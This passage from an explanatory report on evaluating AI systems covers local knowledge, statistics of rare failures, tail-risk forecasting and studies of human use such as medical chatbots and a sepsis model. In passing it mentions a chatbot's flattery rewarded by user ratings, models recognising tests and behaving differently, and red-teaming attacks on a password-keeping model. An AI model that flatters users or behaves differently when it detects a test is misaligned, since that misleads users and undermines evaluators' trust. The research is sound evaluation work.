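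Even so, a developer who has kept the transcripts can grade them again, while Hayek's planners had only statistical totals and couldn't recover the particulars from them. The developer needs a nurse at the clinic to explain what "rounds" means, but only once, and can then search every clinic's records for the word.

Rapid change matters for some failures and hardly at all for others. The clinic may move its rounds from Thursday to Friday without telling the developer. But the developer decides when to update the model, so it knows about updates before anyone else and can test their effects. Slow communication is also often not the obstacle. OpenAI's leaders had heard about users' delusions seven months before the company published an estimate of them, which was enough time for a planning board to meet several times.

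Hayek's conclusion that people on the spot should decide is the hardest part of his argument to apply to AI failures. His shipper can see that a ship is half empty, earns money by filling it and has the power to do so. A user of AI may be unable to recognise a failure. The doctor might sign the note without reading it closely, and the patient might blame the side effects on the illness. In OpenAI's A/B test, users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o.

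Factory machines were easier to learn from. Von Hippel and Tyre found that factory staff were the first to observe all 22 surprises, because the machine stopped or did poor work. They believe the special contribution of real use is to produce such obvious symptoms, which engineers can then trace to a cause. A wrong medical note looks just as tidy as a correct one. Unless somebody checks the notes against what patients are supposed to take, the clinic could use the product for a year without discovering the error.

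A user who does recognise a failure may have little reason to act, because the harm falls on someone else. The note-taker saves the doctor an hour a day, while the patient bears the risk. Clinic staff also can't repair the model, which other clinics use too, so the developer has to do it. Staff can correct a note, add an instruction or stop using the product for prescriptions. These decisions belong with them, as Hayek would expect, because they know how much a mistake would matter and who is there to catch it.

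In Hayek's economy, prices would connect the two, but AI failures have no market price. Gogoll makes this point about ethical problems in software, where a design that violates users' privacy adds no visible cost until it has done harm outside the company. If the clinic cancels its subscription, the developer notices the lost income but may never learn why. Lawsuits and insurance premiums can put a price on some failures, usually after the damage is done.

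A developer would need more than a perfect price, because fixing a failure takes information that a price leaves out. Tin users can respond sensibly without knowing why tin has become expensive, but a developer who knows only that medical notes have become worse can't repair them without finding out that the model gets the meaning of "rounds" wrong. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal, which seems to have rewarded flattery, shows the danger of relying on a single summary number.

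Hayek's concession about experts applies to much of AI evaluation. Pharmacologists know the highest safe dose of a medicine, and a central test could check whether the note-taker flags any schedule that exceeds it. If fourteen doses is outside the normal range, such a test would catch the error even if nobody involved knew about the nurse's visits. Tests for dangerous capabilities in chemistry or hacking also depend largely on expert knowledge. Central evaluation is weakest when an answer that is wrong in one setting would be normal in another.

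Hayek's account of the problem therefore applies to AI failures better than his solution does. Central evaluators do lack local knowledge, but they have no equivalent of the price of tin to make up for it, and local people often can't see or repair the failure. Gogoll likewise concludes that handing decisions to the people with local knowledge would not be enough. Somebody has to design a way to pass that knowledge on, and simply inviting reports is unlikely to work. Gogoll notes that an instruction to report anything with ethical implications works only if people can already recognise those implications.

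The engineers in von Hippel's factories instead travelled back and forth between the plant and the laboratory, observing a fault in one and analysing it in the other. The work changed location about twice per problem on average, and up to seven times. This apparently took less effort than moving all the factory's knowledge to the laboratory, because they carried only what the last test had shown to be relevant. An AI developer could work with a sample of clinics in the same way, sending them draft notes and studying their corrections. What it learned would apply to other clinics only if they weren't too different.

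### Whether AI can collect the local knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also challenge Hayek, arguing that sufficiently powerful AI can turn local and even tacit knowledge into data that a company can copy and send to headquarters. AI can also process far more of this data than any human manager. If so, central control of a business becomes more attractive. Central evaluation of AI would presumably become more attractive for the same reason, though their chapter is about who should own and direct a business.

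Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run branches of a café chain or, in our example, two clinics. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning what local people need. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so it depends on what the manager stands to gain. The parties later share the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds to the business across every order in which they might join. A manager who owns the local clinic could run it without headquarters, so they receive more of the reward for extra effort.

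Suppose first that the manager's knowledge can't be transferred. Headquarters gains nothing from owning a clinic that it doesn't know how to run, and its ownership gives the manager less reason to make an effort. In the model, local ownership is therefore always better, which is Hayek's conclusion in mathematical form.

Now suppose that AI makes the knowledge transferable. Let v be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters and has one clinic. The number λ (lambda) is how many times more valuable this effort becomes when headquarters coordinates both clinics, and α (alpha) is the share of v that the manager could obtain alone. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's reward for extra effort is:

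central ownership: λv/6

local ownership: v/6 + αv/2

The reward is therefore larger under central ownership if λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' own incentive to invest is also stronger under central ownership, so this condition is enough to make centralisation better. To meet it, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable if a manager could get 20% of the value alone, and more than 3.4 times as valuable if the manager could get 80%.

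A second version of the model limits how many sites headquarters can keep track of. With N sites, of which it can process K, the condition becomes:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 clinics and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow only 20 of them needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 6. If AI lets it follow all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough. This formalises the claim that more processing power favours the centre.

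The result depends on the strong assumptions that knowledge can move either completely or not at all, that local managers can't cooperate without headquarters, and that every site benefits equally from coordination. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also have in mind AI that can do all human cognitive work. The model shows what would follow if such AI made local knowledge transferable, but it doesn't show whether AI can do that.

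Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's best evidence on that question comes from retail. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to decide when each store should mix dough and hand out free samples. By 1991 Walmart had a system that produced orders for individual stores automatically, and managers at headquarters chose what each would stock. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that such trends need not continue. Concentration may also rise for reasons unrelated to knowledge, so the examples of individual companies are more informative than the national figures.

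These examples show that a company can sometimes centralise knowledge that Hayek would have left to the shopkeeper. But retail is an unusually favourable case, because the till records the outcome that matters to the company, such as a customer buying peppermint ice cream. The note-taker records what the doctor said and its own note, but the outcome that matters happens days later in a patient's kitchen. Better processing can't recover information that no system has recorded, although a capable model might at least flag "twice, on rounds" as ambiguous and request clarification.

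Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that AI may do worse in rare situations with little or no data, which in medicine is where errors affecting safety matter most. They expect such exceptions to account for a shrinking share of the economy. They may well be right, but this should reassure an evaluator less than an economist, because if AI handles the common cases correctly, the remaining failures will be concentrated in the unusual ones, however small their share of total output.

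Acemoglu, whose column appeared two years before their chapter, doubts that even a very powerful language model could do what Hayek considered impossible. He reads Hayek as concerned with how information is created as much as with how it is used, so a machine that processes existing data addresses only part of the problem. The doctors' habit of dictating in fragments illustrates this, because no data about it existed before they had the machine. Acemoglu also worries that a few companies will come to control most people's information. He suggests that regulation may now be needed to keep knowledge and power decentralised, although Hayek's admirers have usually used his work to argue against regulation.

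In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Avi Goldfarb argues that knowledge could instead move from the center to local businesses. He says that headquarters already hold much tacit knowledge, in areas such as marketing and supply chains, and that franchise manuals specify many local decisions. AI could give a small business the skills of a large one, especially if many competing AI models are widely available. He also questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of one company.

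Applied to evaluation, Goldfarb's argument suggests that the clinic could do some of the testing itself. Its staff could ask a model to write a hundred dictations in the clinic's own phrasing, run them through the note-taker and check the results before using the note-taker with patients. They have the local knowledge that the developer lacks, and the testing would require little technical skill. But they might not think to include "rounds", because they use the word every day and have no reason to find it strange.

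## What a limited number of tests can show about rare failures

Suppose the clinic runs its hundred invented dictations through the note-taker and every note comes out right. The staff can be fairly sure that errors aren't common, but the note-taker could still get almost 3 notes in 100 wrong, which would mean one or two wrong notes a day if it writes 50. How much a clean result proves depends on the number of tests and on how closely they resemble later use, though the number is easier to assess.

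### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Let p be the prevalence of a failure, and let an evaluator pick n conversations independently and at random from the same mix that users will produce. A single conversation is free of the failure with probability 1 − p, so all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The evaluator therefore sees the failure at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^n

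Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of 1 million would probably miss. Under the formula, the chance of catching it is about 9.5%. If people then have a billion conversations with the system, they will encounter the failure about 100 times. The evaluator would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of catching it beforehand.

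The same formula gives an upper bound on a failure's prevalence when n tests produce no failures. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the prevalence at which a result this clean would have only a 5% chance of happening. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher prevalence would make the clean result even less likely, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound. After a million clean tests, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure occurs in fewer than 3 conversations per million, which could still mean about 3,000 cases in a billion conversations.

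This is good enough for many purposes. A developer who only needs to know that a minor fault affects fewer than one conversation in 10,000 can find out with 30,000 clean tests. Testing is harder for failures so harmful that even a handful would be too many. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

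In practice, one occurrence may not be enough to reveal a failure, because somebody has to notice it. Williams and colleagues checked ChatGPT traffic after the release of GPT-5.4 for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't yet on their list. They assumed that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in a sample of about 700,000. They allowed for up to 10 new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them. The audit could therefore rule out only new kinds with a prevalence above about 0.003%, which would be expected to appear about 20 times in the sample. The 3/n rule would have given a limit about seven times lower, but it applies only if the audit catches every case.

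False alarms also make rare failures hard to measure. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations and the grader wrongly flags one in 1,000, then a million conversations will produce about 10 real failures and 1,000 false alarms. Unless someone reads every flagged conversation, the evaluator will report a failure rate about a hundred times too high.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The calculations so far concern one failure at a time. An evaluator may also want to know how much is still missing from the list of failures. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out a surprisingly simple answer, now called the Good–Turing estimate. Count the types of failure that appeared exactly once in the sample and divide by the number of conversations:

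chance that the next conversation shows a new type ≈ (types seen exactly once) / n

This works because any conversation can be removed from the sample and treated as the next one to arrive. It shows a new type of failure only if no conversation left in the sample shows that type. If each conversation shows at most one type, the share that would show a new type is the number of types that appear exactly once in the full sample, divided by n.

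If an evaluator finds 12 types of failure that each appear only once in a sample of 100,000 conversations, about 12 in every 100,000 further conversations will show a type absent from the sample. That comes to about 120,000 in a billion conversations. The estimate doesn't measure how many new types there are or how bad they will be. Those 120,000 conversations might contain a few dozen new types or many thousands, and all of them might be trivial.

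The result also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts failures. An evaluator who counts "wrong dose" as a single type will have fewer types seen only once than one who separates confusion over shorthand from confusion over units. The clinic's "rounds" error would count as new only under the finer sorting.

### The experience with conventional software

Testing conventional software tends to find the frequent faults first, so a long stretch of successful debugging may leave many rare ones in place. In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM studied the faults that customers had encountered in the company's programs. About a third were so rare that each would cause a problem on a single installation only once every 5,000 years or so, on average. IBM learned of them only because so many customers were running the programs.

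In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software on which lives depend. A common target in aviation is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 34 years on 10,000 computers running at once.

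In the same year Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, what a clean record says about the future. They found that a system that has run without failure for some period has only about an even chance of getting through another period of the same length. A version of this result for separate tests is easy to derive. Assume that the evaluator starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the chance that the next m uses are also clean is:

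(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If an evaluator has only test results to go on, and every test was free of failures, the chance that the same number of later uses will also be free of failures is about one half. After a million clean tests, the chance that users will have a billion conversations without a failure is about 0.1%. To be more confident, the evaluator needs other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system works. Engineers can sometimes provide this for a small control program, but it is much harder to provide for a large language model.

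AI evaluators can at least run a great many test conversations at once, and most chatbot failures are far less serious than a plane crash. Pessimism about testing applies to the small set of failures that a developer can't allow even once, which would include serious help with a biological weapon.

### Searching, oversampling and correcting

All of this assumes that the evaluator samples at random. Evaluators can instead search for failures deliberately, as red teams do.

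Like any stress test, a search for failures does not show how likely those failures are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red teaming succeeds by shifting towards prompts that cause failures.

One way to keep the probability is to oversample risky cases by a known amount and correct for it afterwards, a method called stratified sampling. Suppose 1% of conversations with an assistant are about medicines. An evaluator who suspects that these are the risky ones tests 50,000 of them and 50,000 of the rest, and finds 50 failures in the first group and none in the second. The failure rate is 0.1% in the medicine group, which makes up 1% of use, so the estimate for all use is:

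0.01 × 0.1% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.001%

A random sample of 100,000 conversations would have contained about one such failure, whereas the evaluator now has 50 to study and a much better estimate of the rate among medicine conversations. But zero failures in 50,000 other conversations only shows that their rate is below 0.006%, which is six times the estimated overall rate. Oversampling therefore helps a great deal if the evaluator has correctly guessed where failures are concentrated, but if the guess is wrong, most failures may be in the group that was sampled less heavily. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a future improvement to deployment simulation.

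A language model picks its words partly at random, so a prompt that it usually refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without using tricks to get around the safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For the most cautious model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

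Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so the team built an unsafe version of each model by adjusting its internal activity, and sampled from that instead. Each harmful answer then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it:

estimated risk = average of (original model's probability of the answer ÷ unsafe model's probability of it), counting harmless answers as zero

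For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and the original model was 500 times less likely to give each of them. Each counts as 1/500 of a harmful answer, so they add up to 0.2, and the original model's estimated risk is 0.2/1,000, or 2 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method needs access to the model's internals, so an outside tester who can only chat with the model can't use it.

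The team also found that testing a single prompt may reveal little. The model Phi-4 had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia. When another model reworded the question, without trying to make a harmful answer more likely, the chance rose to 19%. A tester who had tried only the original wording, even thousands of times, would probably have recorded the topic as safe.

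Eshra and colleagues use a different method, which needs only prompts and responses and reaches a rare failure through a series of fairly common steps. Their program tests a first batch of prompts, keeps, say, the 10% that came closest to the failure, and generates new prompts near these. It then does the same with the new batch, and so on. If the failure lies five such steps away, its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100,000, but no step depends on an event rarer than one in ten.

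Eshra and colleagues used this method to study excessively long answers and endless repetition, and needed as few as 200 evaluations for an estimate. But the program builds its prompts from random points in another model's representation of words, so they aren't a sample of what people type. The researchers say their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating prevalence in deployment. The method therefore solves half of the problem with red teaming, because it estimates the probability of a failure, but not for the prompts that users write.

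### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly from Anthropic, try to forecast failures that no test has produced. They argue that searching for failures can turn up some too rare ever to occur in use and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. They instead measure how close each test came to failing. River engineers similarly estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

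They first estimate, for each query in a small evaluation set, the probability that the model will respond with the harmful behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. It can be tiny and still informative, since a query with a 1% chance of producing the behaviour is more worrying than one with a one-in-a-billion chance, even if the model refused both when tested.

Next they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p, and take the ten highest scores. In a set of 1,000 queries, the top score is roughly what one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth is roughly what one in 100 reaches. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, extreme events such as record floods, predicts that for many kinds of data these top scores will rise in a nearly straight line as the logarithm of the number of queries grows. Finally, they fit that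 line and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

With invented numbers, suppose the score rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in queries:

| Riskiest query in | Score | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | measured |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | forecast |

In the evaluation, no query had much more than a 1% chance of working, but the forecast is that 100,000 attempts will include at least one query with about a 20% chance.

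Jones and colleagues tested whether a small sample of queries can predict the worst result in a much larger set. A model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the team measured how likely four Claude models were to respond with a particular harmful sentence. They then used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

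Ordinary queries evidently provide little information about the worst ones. A bell curve fitted to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, against 34% for the line fitted to the top ten, and an underestimate is the more dangerous mistake. The difference was greater in forecasts of how many queries would cross a fixed threshold that almost none had crossed in the evaluation. Those forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average with the line, and by a factor of at least 2,000 with the bell curve.

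The method also sometimes fails badly. Across all settings, the mean error in forecasting the riskiest query was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the true probabilities were very small, so even these errors were small in absolute terms, but a developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off.

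Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed sentence, but it could reveal the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the best query would succeed in more than half of attempts. Angell and colleagues propose their reweighting method as a way to get such probabilities with less computation. They also forecast the worst case on unseen queries, with good results, but this was a mild test of extrapolation because the unseen set was only about twice the size of the evaluation set and both came from rewordings of the same 309 questions.

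*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports a harder test. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats and measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, they forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 and came out too low by a factor of about 60, even though this was a much shorter extrapolation than most of those Jones and colleagues attempted. One likely reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for a substance from the same instructions, whereas people are offensive in many unrelated ways.

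Schwarzer and Niekum explain that such errors can arise when the line bends beyond the last measured point, or when later use includes a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the evaluation. To demonstrate the second problem, they built an experiment in which a model has to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are unusually effective attacks. By the detection formula, a sample of 44 prompts has a 13% chance of including one of these attacks, while a sample of 891 has a 94% chance. The line fitted to the 44 prompts usually describes only the weaker attacks, so its forecast is too low. Because they designed the experiment to make the forecast fail, it shows that this kind of error is possible but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

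Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst cases follow the line, which reduced the squared forecast error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. But a more predictable model isn't necessarily safer. In one run without their usual safeguard, the forecast became far more accurate while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, training made the worst case much safer. The largest models they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

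Trying each prompt only a few times also limits what an evaluator can learn. If an evaluator tries many prompts once each and gets harmful answers to 1% of them, every prompt might produce a harmful answer 1% of the time, or 1% of the prompts might always produce one and the rest never. If users then try each prompt 1,000 times, nearly every prompt will produce a harmful answer at least once in the first case, but only 1% of them will in the second. The evaluator can distinguish the two cases by trying the same prompts again, but not by testing more prompts once each.

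*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves a general version of this for any fixed number of tries. The paper studies mathematics and coding problems, where the question is whether a model ever succeeds, but the argument also applies to harmful answers. With 16 tries per problem, the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 tries was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst, even with unlimited problems. A forecaster can narrow this range by assuming a particular curve, but the extra precision then comes from the assumption rather than the data.

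### What tests and future use must have in common

Every method in this section depends on how the tests relate to later use. The 3/n rule and the Good–Turing estimate require tests drawn from the same mix of situations as later use. Stratified sampling allows a different mix, but the evaluator has to know what share of later use each group makes up. Extrapolation works only if the worst cases in later use continue the pattern of the worst cases in the tests.

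If part of future use is of a kind that the tests left out, the guarantee weakens very quickly. Call that part s. The tests say nothing about it, so in the worst case every conversation in it fails, and the upper bound becomes:

(1 − s) × 3/n + s

After a million tests without a failure, the bound is 3 failures per million conversations if deployment brings no new kind of use. If 0.1% of use is of a new kind, the bound rises to about 1,003 per million. Another billion tests of the old kind would lower it only to about 1,000. Lowering it further would require tests of the new kind or a good argument that the new kind resembles the old.

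Even tests that match deployment very closely may not be enough to predict extreme cases. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of situations can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ enormously in their worst cases, once the number of uses is large enough. In the password experiment, when they forecast the result of mixed attacks from the mildest kind alone, the squared error more than quadrupled.

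Test results reliably predict how often a rare failure will occur only if the tests resemble deployment, and attackers deliberately change the conditions of deployment. A bypass that one user in 10 million would find by chance may become common within a day if somebody posts it online. Tests are also unrepresentative if the model recognises them, because even a million clean results then show only how it behaves when it recognises a test. Replaying real conversations avoids some of these problems, although the least accurate forecast that Williams and colleagues made for GPT-5.4 was still wrong by a factor of 21. Releasing the system to a few users first gives the evaluator real cases, but any failures can then cause real harm.

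The tests must also be independent, which matters most for errors that depend on local knowledge central evaluators lack. Suppose the note-taker's developer collects 1,000 notes from each of 100 clinics and finds no errors. By the 3/n rule, fewer than 3 notes in 100,000 are wrong. But an error like the one over "rounds" depends on a clinic's customs, which are the same for all its notes. For errors of this kind, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests, one per clinic, and can conclude only that fewer than 3% of clinics have a custom that confuses the product. If one clinic in 1,000 has such a custom, the chance that the sample includes one is 9.5%, and collecting ten times as many notes from the same 100 clinics wouldn't change it.

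## How users, workplaces and later changes alter an AI system's performance

Testing the note-taking software alone, even on a perfectly representative set of dictations, would show only how often it writes a wrong note. Whether a patient takes the wrong dose also depends on what the doctor dictates, whether anyone reads the note before signing it, and whether the nurse has stopped trusting the software because of earlier mistakes.

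### The same models with and without people

The clearest measurement of the difference comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person at home with symptoms and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group.

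When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

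The conversations show where the models' advantage went:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred partly because users left out facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Only 7 of those 16 users added more later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

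The second drop occurred because users didn't recognise good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant trusted the model because it "seemed pretty confident", while another held back information to test it.

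Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. Users named 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave longer lists would have had more chances to match. But this can't explain why people with a model did worse than people without one.

The usual tests would not have predicted the result. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% where the people using it scored below 20%. Users did badly at giving the models the relevant facts, which an exam question supplies in a tidy paragraph.

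Simulated users were not much better at predicting how real users would do. The team had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations, and it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them. When simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only about 2 to 3 points higher at choosing the level of care, and no higher at naming conditions. The simulated users also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. OpenAI's newer tests for mental distress also rely on simulated users. These may be more lifelike, but the tests need the same comparison with real people.

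The participants were not ill, and the scenarios covered only common conditions. The three models were available between August and October 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. More medical knowledge would help models choose the right level of care, but it could hardly help them name conditions, which they already did almost perfectly without users. A model that asked for missing facts and made clear which suggestion mattered most might do much better. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on benchmarks will carry over to real users, and they recommend testing with people before release.

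Such testing is inexpensive. The participants in this study cost £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total, so a developer could easily have run it to check for this failure before launching a medical chatbot.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. Professionals may also rely on a system too little. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) studied a tool used in Kenyan clinics. It uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes and flags serious concerns in red. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and not at all in 232. The panel judged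 their response justified in 284 cases. Most of the unjustified responses must therefore have involved good advice that the clinician didn't fully follow.

### Two older cases

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. In Thai clinics, nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the normal-looking images to a specialist, who usually replied within one to two weeks. Google developed a deep-learning system that could give a result on the spot. It had already performed well against human graders on 25,326 Thai images (*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, 2019), but all of these images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess.

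Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed the system and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics. To protect its accuracy, the system rejected unclear photographs. The nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. When nurses could see nothing wrong with an eye, they sometimes tried to get around the rejection by retaking or editing the photograph. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and one nurse said her clinic had screened only 10 patients in two hours.

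An accuracy score based only on gradable images leaves out the patients whose images the system rejects. If a system rejects 20% of images and is right about 95% of the rest, only 76 patients in 100 leave with a correct result. Google didn't know how good the photographs that nurses could take in those rooms would be, or how fast the connection was. A pilot of a few days in one clinic would probably have revealed both, and the fieldwork served as such a pilot because it took place before wide deployment. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later ran a trial at several sites, reported in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. They found Google's system about as accurate as retina specialists, but warned that anyone introducing it should consider local conditions and workflows.

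A pilot might not have been enough in the second case. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, built a model to warn hospital staff which patients were at risk, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The study measured the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

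The Epic Sepsis Model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those patients had sepsis. In 1,000 hospitalisations, that means roughly 180 alerts, which would catch about 22 of the roughly 70 sepsis cases. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) likewise reports that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients.

Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when staff intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, points out that the model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Epic lacked a reliable record of who had sepsis and when it began, because bills and orders show only what staff noticed.

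A pilot would have revealed the large number of alerts within days, but it would have revealed the poor predictions only if somebody had scored them against an independent definition of sepsis. A pilot that used billing codes could have reproduced Epic's own figure. The Michigan team identified the poor predictions without a pilot, using the hospital's stored records. Epic disputed the study, and Singh accepts that the company's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition.

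### A proposal to study use on a large scale

In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) want to study such problems systematically. They use "user entropy" to mean the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt tools to their own purposes, which they argue most evaluations treat as noise. Their Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to give the same realistic tasks to thousands of remote participants and to scripted chatbot sessions.

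The participants would report what they did with the system, including when they corrected it, worked around it or gave up. FRAME would then classify the human and scripted sessions by the same rules and regularly publish figures on problems such as reworking, over-reliance and the extra effort particular groups need. Comparing the two kinds of session would directly measure, for many products, the gap that Bean and colleagues found. Schwartz and Waters report no trial results for this plan and leave the exact formulas for later.

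FRAME would spare each organisation the cost of recruiting its own panel, and it would protect confidential data by recreating workplaces instead of entering them. But recreating workplaces is also its main weakness as a way of finding local failures, because a recreated workplace contains only the details that someone thought to mention. Remote participants would probably have revealed nothing about the light in Thai clinics or the rural clinic's "rounds".

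### Changes after the test

A test may also become outdated when the system changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes memory from learning. A chatbot with memory looks up earlier information and adds it to the model's input, but the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) stay the same. The initiative concludes that an evaluation of such a model remains valid until the developer's next update.

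This is true of the model but not entirely of the product, because memory can add months of history to a question that a tester asked without any. Nicholls and colleagues found that a long history made GPT-4o's answers riskier.

Editing a system's instructions can also change a product quickly, as when OpenAI rewrote ChatGPT's system prompt to curb its sycophancy. A deployer can edit its own instructions just as easily, and the developer may never know.

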